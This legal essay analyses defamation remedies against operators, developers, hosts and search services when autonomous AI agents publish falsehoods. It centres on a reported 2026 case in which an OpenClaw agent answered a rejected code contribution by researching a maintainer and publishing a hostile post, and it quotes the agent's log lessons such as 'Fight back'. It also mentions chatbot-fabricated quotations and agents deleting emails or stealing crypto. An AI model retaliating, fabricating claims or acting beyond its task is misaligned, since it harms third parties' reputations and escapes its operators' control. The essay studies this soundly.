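# Remedies for people whose reputations are damaged by autonomous AI agents

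## What the law protects and who can be held responsible

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. The law developed to deal with statements made by people and newspapers, but AI systems now also write false and damaging statements about real people. Some of these systems are agents, which take actions such as publishing a post without a person approving each step. Someone harmed by such a post can sue for money or try to have the text deleted, corrected, or hidden from searches for their name. How well these remedies work depends on whom the person pursues and which country's law applies.

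Suppose a man runs an AI agent that writes a blog about local schools. He gave it the topic, an account on a blogging platform and permission to post, and he rarely looks at what it writes. It publishes a post saying that a teacher, Ruth Calder, lost her last job for stealing from a school trip fund. In fact, she left for a job nearer home. The platform keeps the post online, and a search engine shows it to anyone who looks up her name. A head teacher about to interview her asks a chatbot about her, and the chatbot repeats the story as fact.

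Calder has four kinds of possible defendant. The man is the operator, meaning the person or firm that sets an agent running and gives it instructions and accounts. The developer is the company that made the model or the AI product. The chatbot also has a developer, perhaps a different one, whose product made its own false statement to the head teacher. The platform is the host, and the search engine is the search service.

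These four control different things. The operator can delete the post and switch off the agent but cannot change what the chatbot tells people. The developer of the agent's model is probably the defendant most able to pay damages, but it may have no access to the blog. The host can take the page down, while the search service can only stop linking to it.

There are four kinds of remedy. The first is money, which lawyers call damages. The second is removal, which the host or operator may agree to or a court may compel through an injunction, here an order to stop making or spreading the statement. The third is correction, such as a retraction on the blog or a change to what the chatbot produces when someone asks about Calder. The fourth is delisting, which removes a page from the search results for a person's name but leaves the page online. Calder may well need several of these, since damages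 from the operator would not correct the chatbot's output.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, defamation is mainly state law, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. The elements usually come from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law written by judges, lawyers and professors at the American Law Institute. A Rhode Island court quoted the 1977 version in an opinion available on Justia. Under that version, the plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement about them, unprivileged publication of it to a third party, at least negligence, and damage, except where the law allows the claim without proof of special loss.

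The American Law Institute is now rewriting that text, partly because of the internet. Its members approved the chapter on the elements on 20 May 2026 (*Daily Update*, 2026). Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two law professors drafting the new version, went through the elements in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, and they are fairly easy to apply to Calder's case.

To be defamatory, a statement must make a factual claim that someone could check, and the claim must be materially false. A false claim that a teacher stole from the trip fund qualifies. Calling her dreary is an opinion, and a true report of a theft would not be defamatory however much it hurt her. The statement must also identify her, though it need not name her if people who know her would recognise her from the details.

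The next element is publication, which in defamation law means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. Lidsky gives the example of a caller who tells you that you are a criminal. You may be very upset, but nobody else thinks less of you, so you have no defamation claim. Calder would be in the same position if the chatbot had repeated the theft story only to her. Publication is easier to show for the blog post. The Digital Media Law Project, a guide for online publishers, tells its readers to assume that anything they put on the internet meets this requirement.

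For centuries, defamation plaintiffs often did not have to prove harm. At common law, a court presumed damage from the publication of a written defamation, and a jury could award a substantial sum with no evidence of loss. Plaintiffs suing over spoken defamation normally had to prove financial loss, except in four categories. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, an extract from the new draft, lists them as accusations of serious crime, of unfitness for one's trade or profession, of a "loathsome" disease, and of unchastity. A claim that a teacher stole from her school falls into the first category and arguably the second. The new draft drops the distinction between written and spoken words.

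Presumed damages would help Calder because employers who read the post and pass her over will rarely tell her why. But the Supreme Court limited presumed damages in the same case that settled what a private person has to prove about fault.

### Public figures and private figures

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a newspaper advertisement about police action against civil rights demonstrators. Some of its statements were false, and he had won $500,000, as FIRE's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* recounts. Under Alabama law, truth was the newspaper's only defence, even if it had acted carefully and in good faith. The Supreme Court thought that such a rule would deter people from criticising officials. It held that a public official can recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving "actual malice", which means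 that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard of whether it was. Proof of spite is not required. Three years later the Court extended the rule to public figures who hold no office.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974; text on Justia) dealt with private individuals. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Leninist", accused him of leading a plot to frame the officer, and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had checked none of it. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge overturned the award because the article concerned a public issue.

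The Supreme Court disagreed with the judge. It held that states may let private figures recover by proving less than actual malice, so long as they do not impose liability without fault. In practice that usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Court gave two reasons for giving private people more protection. It wrote that the "first remedy of any victim of defamation is self-help", meaning contradicting the lie in public, which well-known people can do far more effectively. It put more weight on the second reason, that people who seek office or prominence have accepted some risk of attack and private people have not.

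Some people are so famous that they count as public figures in every context. More commonly, a person becomes a public figure on a limited range of issues by stepping into a particular controversy. Gertz was neither, although he had written books and served on civic committees; none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. Calder is very probably a private figure too. If she had led a well-known campaign over school funding, she might be a public figure on that subject, but an invented theft would seem to fall outside it.

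A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for "actual injury", and gets no presumed or punitive damages. Actual injury includes damage to standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish. The plaintiff must present evidence of these harms but need not put a dollar value on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed presumed damages in such cases when the statement is on a matter of purely private concern, though it is arguable whether a schoolteacher's honesty is such a matter. According to the Digital Media Law Project, some states also require the plaintiff to ask for a correction before claiming certain kinds of damages.

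### Fault when nobody chose the words

These rules assume that somebody knew something or should have. They fit an agent's post badly, because the model that composed the sentence about Calder is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, and nobody at the company that built it or at the operator's house had ever thought the sentence, let alone doubted it. Two lawyers at the firm White & Case note in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that the American framework presumes an identifiable human speaker. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, and AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, the people who use them might escape liability altogether. They would instead use objective standards, which look at conduct.

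Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks existing law is already adequate. His best example is a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The court allowed liability for libel even though nobody had meant to print that. Dickinson thinks the claim rests on culpability and publication, whether the error began in a person's head or in a badly designed or badly run machine. In his view, a plaintiff can hold a developer liable by showing either that a defective design caused the false statement, or that the developer learned of the statement and kept publishing it when it could have corrected the error.

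The directory case shows that a defendant can be held responsible for words it did not write. It helps less in deciding what counts as carelessness, because the phone company could proofread its page against a correct slogan, whereas an agent's post has no correct original to check against.

An operator may also not count as the publisher of a post he hasn't read. Robert Post, the other professor drafting the new Restatement, says in The ALI Adviser interview that you cannot publish a defamation unless you actually know the content of what you transmitted. Calder's operator had not read the post, so on a literal reading he published nothing until someone showed it to him. A newspaper's owner may not have read today's edition either, but the paper's staff have, and the company is legally responsible for them. With the agent, there is no such employee. Dickinson reads an earlier draft, from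 2024, as requiring only intentional or negligent communication, a test the operator would meet much more easily. Neither wording was written with AI agents in mind, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

Actual malice is even harder to prove. Under the settled rule repeated in *Gertz*, failing to investigate is not reckless disregard; the defendant must have had a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false. An operator who was asleep while the agent ran had no awareness of the statement at all. This has a perverse result for public figures: the less an operator supervises the agent, the weaker their case against the operator.

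The usual way round this is notice, a message telling a developer, operator or host that a specific statement is false. An operator who leaves the post up after Calder sends him proof can no longer plead ignorance. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose work Dickinson builds on, argues that notice would let even public figures succeed against AI companies, while private figures with provable harm might win without it by showing negligent design. Notice does nothing, however, about people who had already read the statement.

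A more promising question for a private figure like Calder is who was careless in letting this happen. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) considers an agent that published a personal attack no human had reviewed, and divides responsibility between the operator and the developer. The operator's share depends on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer may bear the main responsibility if its product let an agent publish damaging factual claims without narrow permissions or a review step. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to reach a goal and leaves the method to them is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so an operator who set only the goal should not automatically be liable for the agent's methods. On this view, blanket permission to post would not excuse the developer either, because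 agreeing to automatic replies does not mean agreeing to fabricated accusations.

Yao would go further where an agent abandons its task entirely, making the developer strictly liable for a defective product, without proof of carelessness. For defamation, this seems mistaken, or at least much harder to argue than Yao allows. *Gertz* forbids states to impose liability without fault on publishers of defamatory falsehoods, and a plaintiff probably cannot avoid that rule by calling the post a defective product. A negligent design claim does not have this problem because it requires fault. Yao also reports that a California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a complete defence. The plaintiff still has to prove fault.

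Lidsky, writing as a scholar with Daves, would be more lenient with developers. *Inevitable Errors* calls for "breathing space" for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A developer would be treated as a distributor of information, like a bookshop, if it warned users about hallucinations and kept search records for a time so that plaintiffs could trace the harm. Users who negligently spread a falsehood would be liable, as careless journalists are. This works fairly well for the head teacher's chatbot, where a person reads the answer and decides whether to pass it on. It works less well for the blog, because no person reviewed the story before it was published. Even the operator, the closest equivalent to a careless journalist, never saw it.

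The host and the search service did not write the post, and in the United States they have separate statutory protection under Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else.

Other countries put less weight on fault. A German court can order a speaker to stop repeating an unlawful false statement without proof that the speaker was to blame. English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false unless the defendant proves it true, and it generally does not require fault. Since the Defamation Act 2013, however, a claimant has had to show serious harm to reputation. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lachaux* (2019) that a mere tendency to injure is no longer enough (UK Human Rights Blog, *“No revolution” says the Supreme Court as it rules on defamation*, 2019).

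## An agent attacks a software maintainer: Scott Shambaugh and MJ Rathbun

Something similar to the invented case of Ruth Calder happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib as a volunteer. Matplotlib is free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had been receiving a lot of poor code produced with AI, so they required every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood it.

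On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make some of matplotlib's code run faster. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software released only weeks earlier that lets AI models work unattended on a person's computer and online accounts. Shambaugh closed the proposal because of the rule. He had written up the improvement himself and set it aside for beginners to practise on. The agent answered the refusal with a link to a blog entry about Shambaugh, which struck the programmer Willison (2026), who covered the affair on his blog on 12 February.

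That entry was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". To write it, the agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, and searched the wider internet for information about him. Shambaugh replied on his own blog, and Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the opening of his post. By his account, the agent argued that he had rejected its code out of ego and fear of competition, that he was insecure and protecting his fiefdom, and that the refusal was a form of discrimination. It also presented made-up details as truth.

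A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is dated the same day as the first and reads like a work log. It lists the commands the agent used to "research the target". Under the heading "Counterattack", it records that the agent wrote a "scathing" post, linked to it from the closed proposal and "made it a permanent public record". Its lessons learned include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

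An apology followed, acknowledging a breach of matplotlib's code of conduct. Particle News' *Matplotlib maintainers rebuff AI agent, lock discussion after bot's public attack* noted that nobody could tell whether the agent or a person had written it. The maintainers restated their rule and closed the discussion to outsiders. The first post was taken down, but GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, and anyone could still open the saved copy at the time of that report. The deletion also didn't affect the second post, which repeats the main accusations next to Shambaugh's username.

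### How much of this the agent did by itself

In his follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought it self-evident that a machine had written and uploaded the text. He was less sure whether a person had told it to. Someone might have ordered the attack, or might have put a standing instruction to retaliate in the agent's "soul document", the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or vaguer instructions might have led the agent to attack him.

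The best outside evidence on whether the agent acted on its own is the account's activity log. Shambaugh described the log in a magazine interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026). The account had worked for 59 hours without a break, and the attack took up only one or two of them. So no one person can have been steering the agent the whole time, but the log does not rule out that somebody typed an instruction during the attack.

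About a week after the attack, the operator published an unsigned statement. Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era* considers it genuine because whoever posted it had access to the agent's GitHub account. The statement contains nothing that identifies the operator, who did not respond when MIT Technology Review tried to make contact. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had scheduled tasks for finding projects and proposing code. The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as "Respond how you want." The operator denied having asked for the attack post or read it before it went up.

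The operator also released the agent's soul document, which is surprisingly mild. Shambaugh points out that it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It includes instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and "champion free speech". One line reads "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and another describes the agent as "a scientific programming God". The only real rules were "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game".

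It isn't clear who wrote all of this. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit its own personality. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted the operator as not knowing which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down". The operator guessed that these changes were made after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The line about the programming god begins "Your a", which suggests that a person typed it, since language models rarely make that mistake.

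Shambaugh mostly believes the operator. He told Weiss that a hands-off operator was "more probable than not". That seems fair, but the main evidence for the crucial hour is still the word of an anonymous person with strong reasons to deny involvement. Shambaugh also thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because either way people now have an easy way to harass strangers. In a lawsuit, though, it would matter a great deal. An operator who asked for the attack is an author who used a machine to write, and a court would treat him or her much like someone who had hired a ghostwriter. The harder questions below arise only if the operator's account is true.

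### The quotations he never gave

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotations and it had made some up when it could not open the page.

Ars Technica quickly retracted the article. Its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, acknowledged that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, against the site's policy. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* and Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later reported that the company had dismissed the senior reporter responsible.

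Shambaugh would probably have had no defamation claim over the invented quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court recognised that an invented quotation can damage someone's reputation, for example by making them seem to admit something discreditable. But the one Shambaugh reproduced on his blog has him warning that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale, which is a sensible remark and close to what he thinks. He got his correction because he could write to an editor and the outlet had its own reputation to protect.

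A person published those quotations, so this was not a second case of an agent publishing on its own. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page lists the Rathbun affair as incident 1373. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard lecturer Jordi Weinstock mentions 2026 mishaps of a different kind, in which agents deleted people's emails en masse and one stole from a crypto wallet.

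### Fact or opinion

Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't think the post was libellous. He is not a lawyer, but he is probably right.

The leading case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Michael Milkovich coached an Ohio high school wrestling team that got into a brawl at a match. After a hearing about the brawl, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone at the match knew in their hearts that Milkovich had lied under oath. The newspaper argued that this was opinion. The Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinions, because a writer could then escape liability by starting an accusation with "I think". The test is whether a reasonable reader would take the words to state or imply a fact that can be proved true or false. The accusation of lying under oath met that test. The Court contrasted it with a remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings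 of Marx and Lenin, which nobody could prove or disprove.

Some of the agent's factual claims about Shambaugh were true, such as that he closed the proposal because an AI agent had made it. Others were misleading. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed improvement and refused "my 36% speedup". But the original proposal, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, took its measurements from the write-up of the issue, and Shambaugh says he did that benchmarking himself. The write-up gave 36% for one situation and 24% for another, and the agent's post mentioned only the higher number. Still, hardly anyone would think worse of an engineer because of a disputed percentage.

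The hurtful parts were about Shambaugh's motives. Courts sometimes treat a claim about motive as factual. One example would be a claim that he rejected the code because a competitor paid him, since the payment either happened or did not. "Ego and insecurity" is much vaguer. The agent also stated what it was relying on, which was the refusal and Shambaugh's earlier contributions. US courts generally protect an unflattering conclusion when the writer accurately states the facts behind it, because readers can look at those facts and reject the conclusion.

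The charge of prejudice is a little more awkward. Accusing a manager of turning people away because of what they are could ruin the manager. Shambaugh told Weiss that this part of the post was technically true but would be shameful only if the author had been a person. The agent's site made clear that it was an AI, and a reader who knows that the rejected contributor is software will understand "discrimination" as an argument about AI policy.

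This protection depends on the reader seeing the whole post. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, Shambaugh imagines a personnel department asking ChatGPT to review his next job application and being told he is "a prejudiced hypocrite". That answer would leave out the code, the rule and the fact that the offended party was a program. A recruiter might well assume it referred to a real incident involving real people. Under *Milkovich*, the answer could count as implying a false fact even though the original post did not. No court has decided such a case, and the defendant would be the chatbot's developer, not the person who ran MJ Rathbun.

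### Whether the operator is liable

If the agent had invented the story about a competitor's payment, the post would clearly be defamatory, and the operator's defence would be that he or she neither wrote nor read it.

The rule that makes an employer automatically liable for its staff does not apply directly to the operator of an AI agent, because in agency law an agent must be a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of that law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

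The operator still cannot simply blame the program. Ayres and Balkin write that AI programs "are not the responsible actors". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. This was a minor Canadian case about a consumer's loss, but MJ Rathbun's operator would be making much the same argument by blaming the agent.

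Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would judge an operator by whether a reasonable person would have set the agent up and left it running in this way. Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the agent attacked him, so negligence would be enough. A defendant might argue that he was already a public figure on the subject of matplotlib's AI rule, but his later fame would not support that argument. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them.

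The case for negligence is fairly good. The operator gave the agent a blog, told it not to back down and let it publish about real people without anyone checking. The operator also did not keep track of what the instructions said. The same software could have been set up more carefully. Under Shambaugh's second post, the operator of another OpenClaw agent manually posted a comment that the agent had written, which mentions an instruction to ask before acting externally.

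In the operator's defense, the instructions were no worse than what many people write when they want a chatbot with some personality, and they included a rule against being unpleasant. OpenClaw was only weeks old. In February 2026 an operator could plausibly say that nobody expected a coding assistant to investigate a stranger and publish an attack on him. That excuse gets weaker each time a similar incident is reported, and by the end of the year it would be hard to make.

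The operator's conduct after the attack might matter more than the original instructions. The Decoder reports that when the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator told it, "You should act more professional", and that the agent ran for six more days after the attack. Under an old rule, a person who knows that a defamatory statement is on display on their property, and who could remove it but unreasonably fails to, can be liable for leaving it there. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court applied this rule to a tavern where someone had written on the wall of the men's toilet about a woman's supposed availability. Her husband rang to demand its removal, and the bartender said he would get to it when he had time. A blog that the operator controls seems comparable to that wall. The claim would cover only the period after the operator knew about the post, which may not have stayed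 up for long.

A public figure would need to prove actual malice, which requires examining somebody's state of mind. *Defamation by AI* proposes "redistributed actual malice", which looks at the people behind an output instead of the program. This is close to what *Sullivan* already requires. The *New York Times* had stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Supreme Court would not infer malice from that. The knowledge had to belong to the people in the organisation who were responsible for publishing. By the same reasoning, the agent's notes about counterattacks and weaponised research prove nothing about what the operator knew, though similar notes by a human blogger would help a plaintiff prove malice.

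Weinstock takes a bleaker view. He sorts agents like dogs, by how dangerous they are and whether they answer to an owner, and he classes MJ Rathbun as a fox, which is fairly harmless but has no owner to sue. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, similarly presents the case as an example of the responsibility gap that opens when a machine cannot answer for what it does. Both descriptions seem slightly off, because MJ Rathbun did have an owner, who picked its models, sent it messages and could turn it off. In Weinstock's terms, it was more like a dog without a collar. The law has reasonable ways of dealing with the owner once somebody identifies them.

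Suing the model's developer instead would be harder than usual, because Shambaugh could not easily find out whose model had written the post. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Finding an anonymous operator

A plaintiff who doesn't know the defendant's name can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas to companies that may know it. Shambaugh told Weiss that a subpoena to GitHub might produce an email address, and one to Google might produce the information linked to that address, "and maybe you track them down." The companies that supplied the models might also have payment records.

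US courts don't grant such requests automatically, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and some people sue only to find out who their critics are. Two state decisions have been especially influential. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey appeals court required a plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous person, quote the exact statements it was suing over, and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge should then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

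*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) is closer to Shambaugh's situation. A pseudonymous poster on a local Delaware website had accused a town councilman of paranoia and mental deterioration. To identify the poster, the state's Supreme Court required the councilman to have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, where a judge can end a case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. It did not require evidence of actual malice, since a plaintiff can hardly prove the state of mind of someone they have not identified. The councilman still lost, because the court thought no reasonable reader would have taken the posts as statements of fact.

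Shambaugh would probably lose for the same reason. He could easily quote the statements, and he could reach the operator through the GitHub account. But he would have to show that "ego and insecurity" is a factual claim, and he has little evidence of harm. Calder would do much better, because she could give the judge her employment records and an accusation that a teacher stole is clearly a factual claim.

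Both decisions assume that there is an anonymous speaker to protect, and it isn't obvious that an agent's operator is one. MJ Rathbun's operator would have to resist the subpoena by claiming a right to speak anonymously, then defend the case by saying that the words were not the operator's speech. A judge might reasonably question whether someone who takes no responsibility for a post should get the protection meant for its author. But the operator did set up a blog and choose to run it under a made-up name, and a court that wrongly orders the operator identified cannot restore their anonymity. Courts have not settled whether this protection covers the operators of agents.

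Even a successful request may produce nothing useful if the accounts hold false details or the companies have deleted their logs. Many states also allow only a year to sue for defamation, so a claim over the first post would expire there in February 2027.

### False light and harassment

Some other claims, such as false light, do not depend on damage to reputation. US law treats false light as a kind of invasion of privacy. It covers publicity that gives a highly offensive and false impression of someone, so it could in theory cover invented personal details that are not defamatory.

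In practice, a false light claim would help Shambaugh very little. Opinions are protected here too, and the usual version requires actual malice even if the plaintiff is a private person. An operator who had not read the post is therefore better protected than under defamation law. Several large states, including New York, Texas and Florida, do not recognise the claim.

Harassment law has a similar problem with intent. Young, writing on the Wake Forest Law Review's website, quotes the federal cyberstalking provision, which applies to people who use an online service with the intent to harass or intimidate someone, among other purposes. It also requires at least two acts, and here there were two posts and a comment on the closed proposal. But if the operator's account is true, the program tried to shame Shambaugh without any person intending it to. The provision also includes a test of substantial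 emotional distress, actual or reasonably expected, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he had never been frightened and that the attack hadn't bothered him personally. He worried that readers would believe it.

These laws would work much better against an operator who ordered the attack, or who kept the agent running after seeing what it was doing to someone. For example, a person who sent a hundred agents to pester an ex-partner could not easily defend themselves by arguing that software chose the insults.

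### What helped him in practice

Shambaugh's main remedy was the one that *Gertz* calls self-help. He published his own account within a day or so, linked to the full discussion on GitHub, and talked to reporters. Matplotlib's other maintainers backed him in public. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent did stop. He also asked GitHub to leave the agent's account visible as a public record, though most people in his position would want every trace removed. The record shows that the author was a machine, and it would preserve evidence for anyone who wanted to investigate.

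He told Weiss that he had been lucky. The agent identified itself as an AI and did not write much like a person. He also knew enough about the technology to realise that the post did not come from a furious stranger who might turn up at his door. A teacher like Calder might not know any of this, and there is no reason to think that thousands of programmers would read her rebuttal if she wrote one.

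Replying only partly worked, even for Shambaugh. Days after the attack, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. Most of these appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, so people read the accusation without his reply or the GitHub discussion.

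## How long damage from search results lasts

Most of the people who sided with the agent against Shambaugh had read its blog without his reply. Ruth Calder, the teacher in the invented example, could face the same problem for years, because a head teacher may look her up next month or in 2031. How long the theft story hurts her depends on how long the page stays online, how long it ranks near the top of a search for her name, and how long its readers believe it.

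The damage a page does to someone's reputation can last for more or less time than the page stays online. A page may sit online for ten years without anyone finding it. Or the operator may delete it the same day, and a head teacher who read it that morning may still feel uneasy about Calder a month later. Deleting or delisting a page doesn't change the minds of people who have already read it, who would need to see a correction and accept it.

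Almost all of the research concerns text that people wrote, so applying it to text that agents wrote is an extrapolation. This seems fair when a searcher can't tell who wrote a page, which is probably the usual situation. The extrapolation is weaker when the page is labeled as machine-written, as MJ Rathbun's site was, because some readers will discount the accusation.

### What a searcher sees

Searchers rely heavily on the order of the results. In a small eye-tracking study of students, *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues rearranged Google's results and found that the students still favoured links near the top, even when those links had less relevant descriptions. A post about Calder is therefore a much bigger problem in first place than in fifteenth.

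For some searches, Google has since added an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with links to a few sources, above the first result. The most widely quoted figures on how people use these summaries come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew's researchers had the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, covering 68,879 different Google searches. They ran the same searches again in April, and 18% produced a summary.

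When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one, though Pew counted leaving the browser for five seconds or more as ending the session.

These figures could mislead because Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others, and people who type a simple factual question might rarely click anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After controlling for the length and form of each query and the habits of individual users, they found that the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. They describe this as an association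 because nobody had assigned the summaries at random.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned whether people saw AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left the results unchanged for one group. For another, it silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally have produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not, a reduction of about 38%. A revised abstract by Agarwal (2026) gives a reduction of 39.8%.

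The top three results gained the most clicks when the summary disappeared. People who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches, and most did not notice the change. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and they visited other sites even less. But many of them dropped out or got around the extension, so this comparison is weak.

Fewer clicks could help or harm Calder. If the summary doesn't mention her, fewer people will reach the blog post. If it repeats the theft story, most searchers will see the accusation in a few dozen words (the median summary in Pew's data had 67) and will never open the page, where a careful reader might notice that an unsupervised program wrote it. The post can also harm her without a click, because its title appears in the results, and a title like "Why Ruth Calder lost her job" does most of the damage by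 itself. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website.

The wording of a search for a person affects whether Google shows a summary. In Pew Research Center's data, 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 60% of those that began with a word like "who" or "why". In March 2025, typing "Ruth Calder" would therefore probably have brought up a list of links, while "why did Ruth Calder leave her last school" would probably have brought up a summary. Google may well show more summaries now. Agarwal and Sen saw them on about 42% of searches in early 2026, though they used a different kind of sample and their participants searched only on desktop computers.

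None of these researchers looked separately at searches for people's names, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. Someone deciding whom to hire has more reason to check than someone looking for a recipe, so the 1% figure probably understates how often an employer would open the source, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What employers do with what they find

The best experiment on whether employers look applicants up, and whether it changes their decisions, is more than a decade old. For *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) invented four male job applicants with the same qualifications and gave each a Facebook profile that showed him to be Muslim, Christian, gay or straight. The CVs did not mention these traits or link to the profiles, so an employer could learn them only by searching for the applicant's name. In 2013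 the researchers sent one application to each of 4,183 US employers and counted the invitations to interview.

The researchers couldn't see who had visited the Facebook profiles. Using Google's figures on searches for the names and LinkedIn's records of profile visits, they estimated that at least 10.33% of employers had searched for the applicant and that the likely share was 28.82%. These rough estimates leave out any employer who searched only after an interview.

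The gay and straight applicants received invitations at nearly the same rate, 10.69% and 10.63%. The Muslim applicant received them from 10.96% of employers and the Christian applicant from 12.64%, a difference that could easily be chance. In counties with many Republican voters, however, the Muslim applicant's rate was 6.25% and the Christian applicant's was 22.58%, while in Democratic counties the two rates were almost the same. The published version of *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* keeps both conclusions, that there was no significant national difference and that there was significant bias in Republican areas. A press release from Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers worked, adds that the regional pattern is a correlation, because nobody can assign a county's politics at random.

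More employers would presumably object to an accusation of theft than to an applicant's religion, so the experiment is more useful to Calder for what it shows about searching. In 121 cases the researchers could identify an employer who had looked at an applicant's profile, and 39.67% of those employers invited him to interview, compared with 11.20% of employers overall. Employers seem to look up the people they are already thinking of hiring.

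That makes the damage larger than the search rate suggests. Suppose one employer in ten searched, which is the low estimate, and a post put off all of them. Calder would lose about a tenth of her invitations if the searchers were typical employers, and more than a third if they all resembled those 121. The second figure is probably too high, because LinkedIn identified mainly the keenest employers, but the first is probably too low.

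*The Edge of Stigma* (2014), an experiment by Christopher Uggen and colleagues, is a closer match to Calder's accusation. They sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction, and employers called that man back about 4 percentage points less often. The employers they interviewed tended to treat an arrest alone as uncertain and gave some applicants the benefit of the doubt. But these applicants disclosed the arrest themselves and could explain it, whereas an employer who finds an accusation online may reject the applicant without asking about it.

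The sociologist Sarah Lageson has studied people whose arrest records and police photographs appear on commercial websites. For *Found Out and Opting Out* (2016), she interviewed people who were trying to get their records sealed or expunged. Many had learned that their records were online only when the subject came up unexpectedly. Some then avoided activities where somebody might look them up, including volunteering at their children's schools. The study was qualitative and its subjects were already seeking help, so it can't show how common this reaction is. Opportunities lost this way would be hard to claim in court, since a plaintiff who never applied for a job has no rejection to show a jury.

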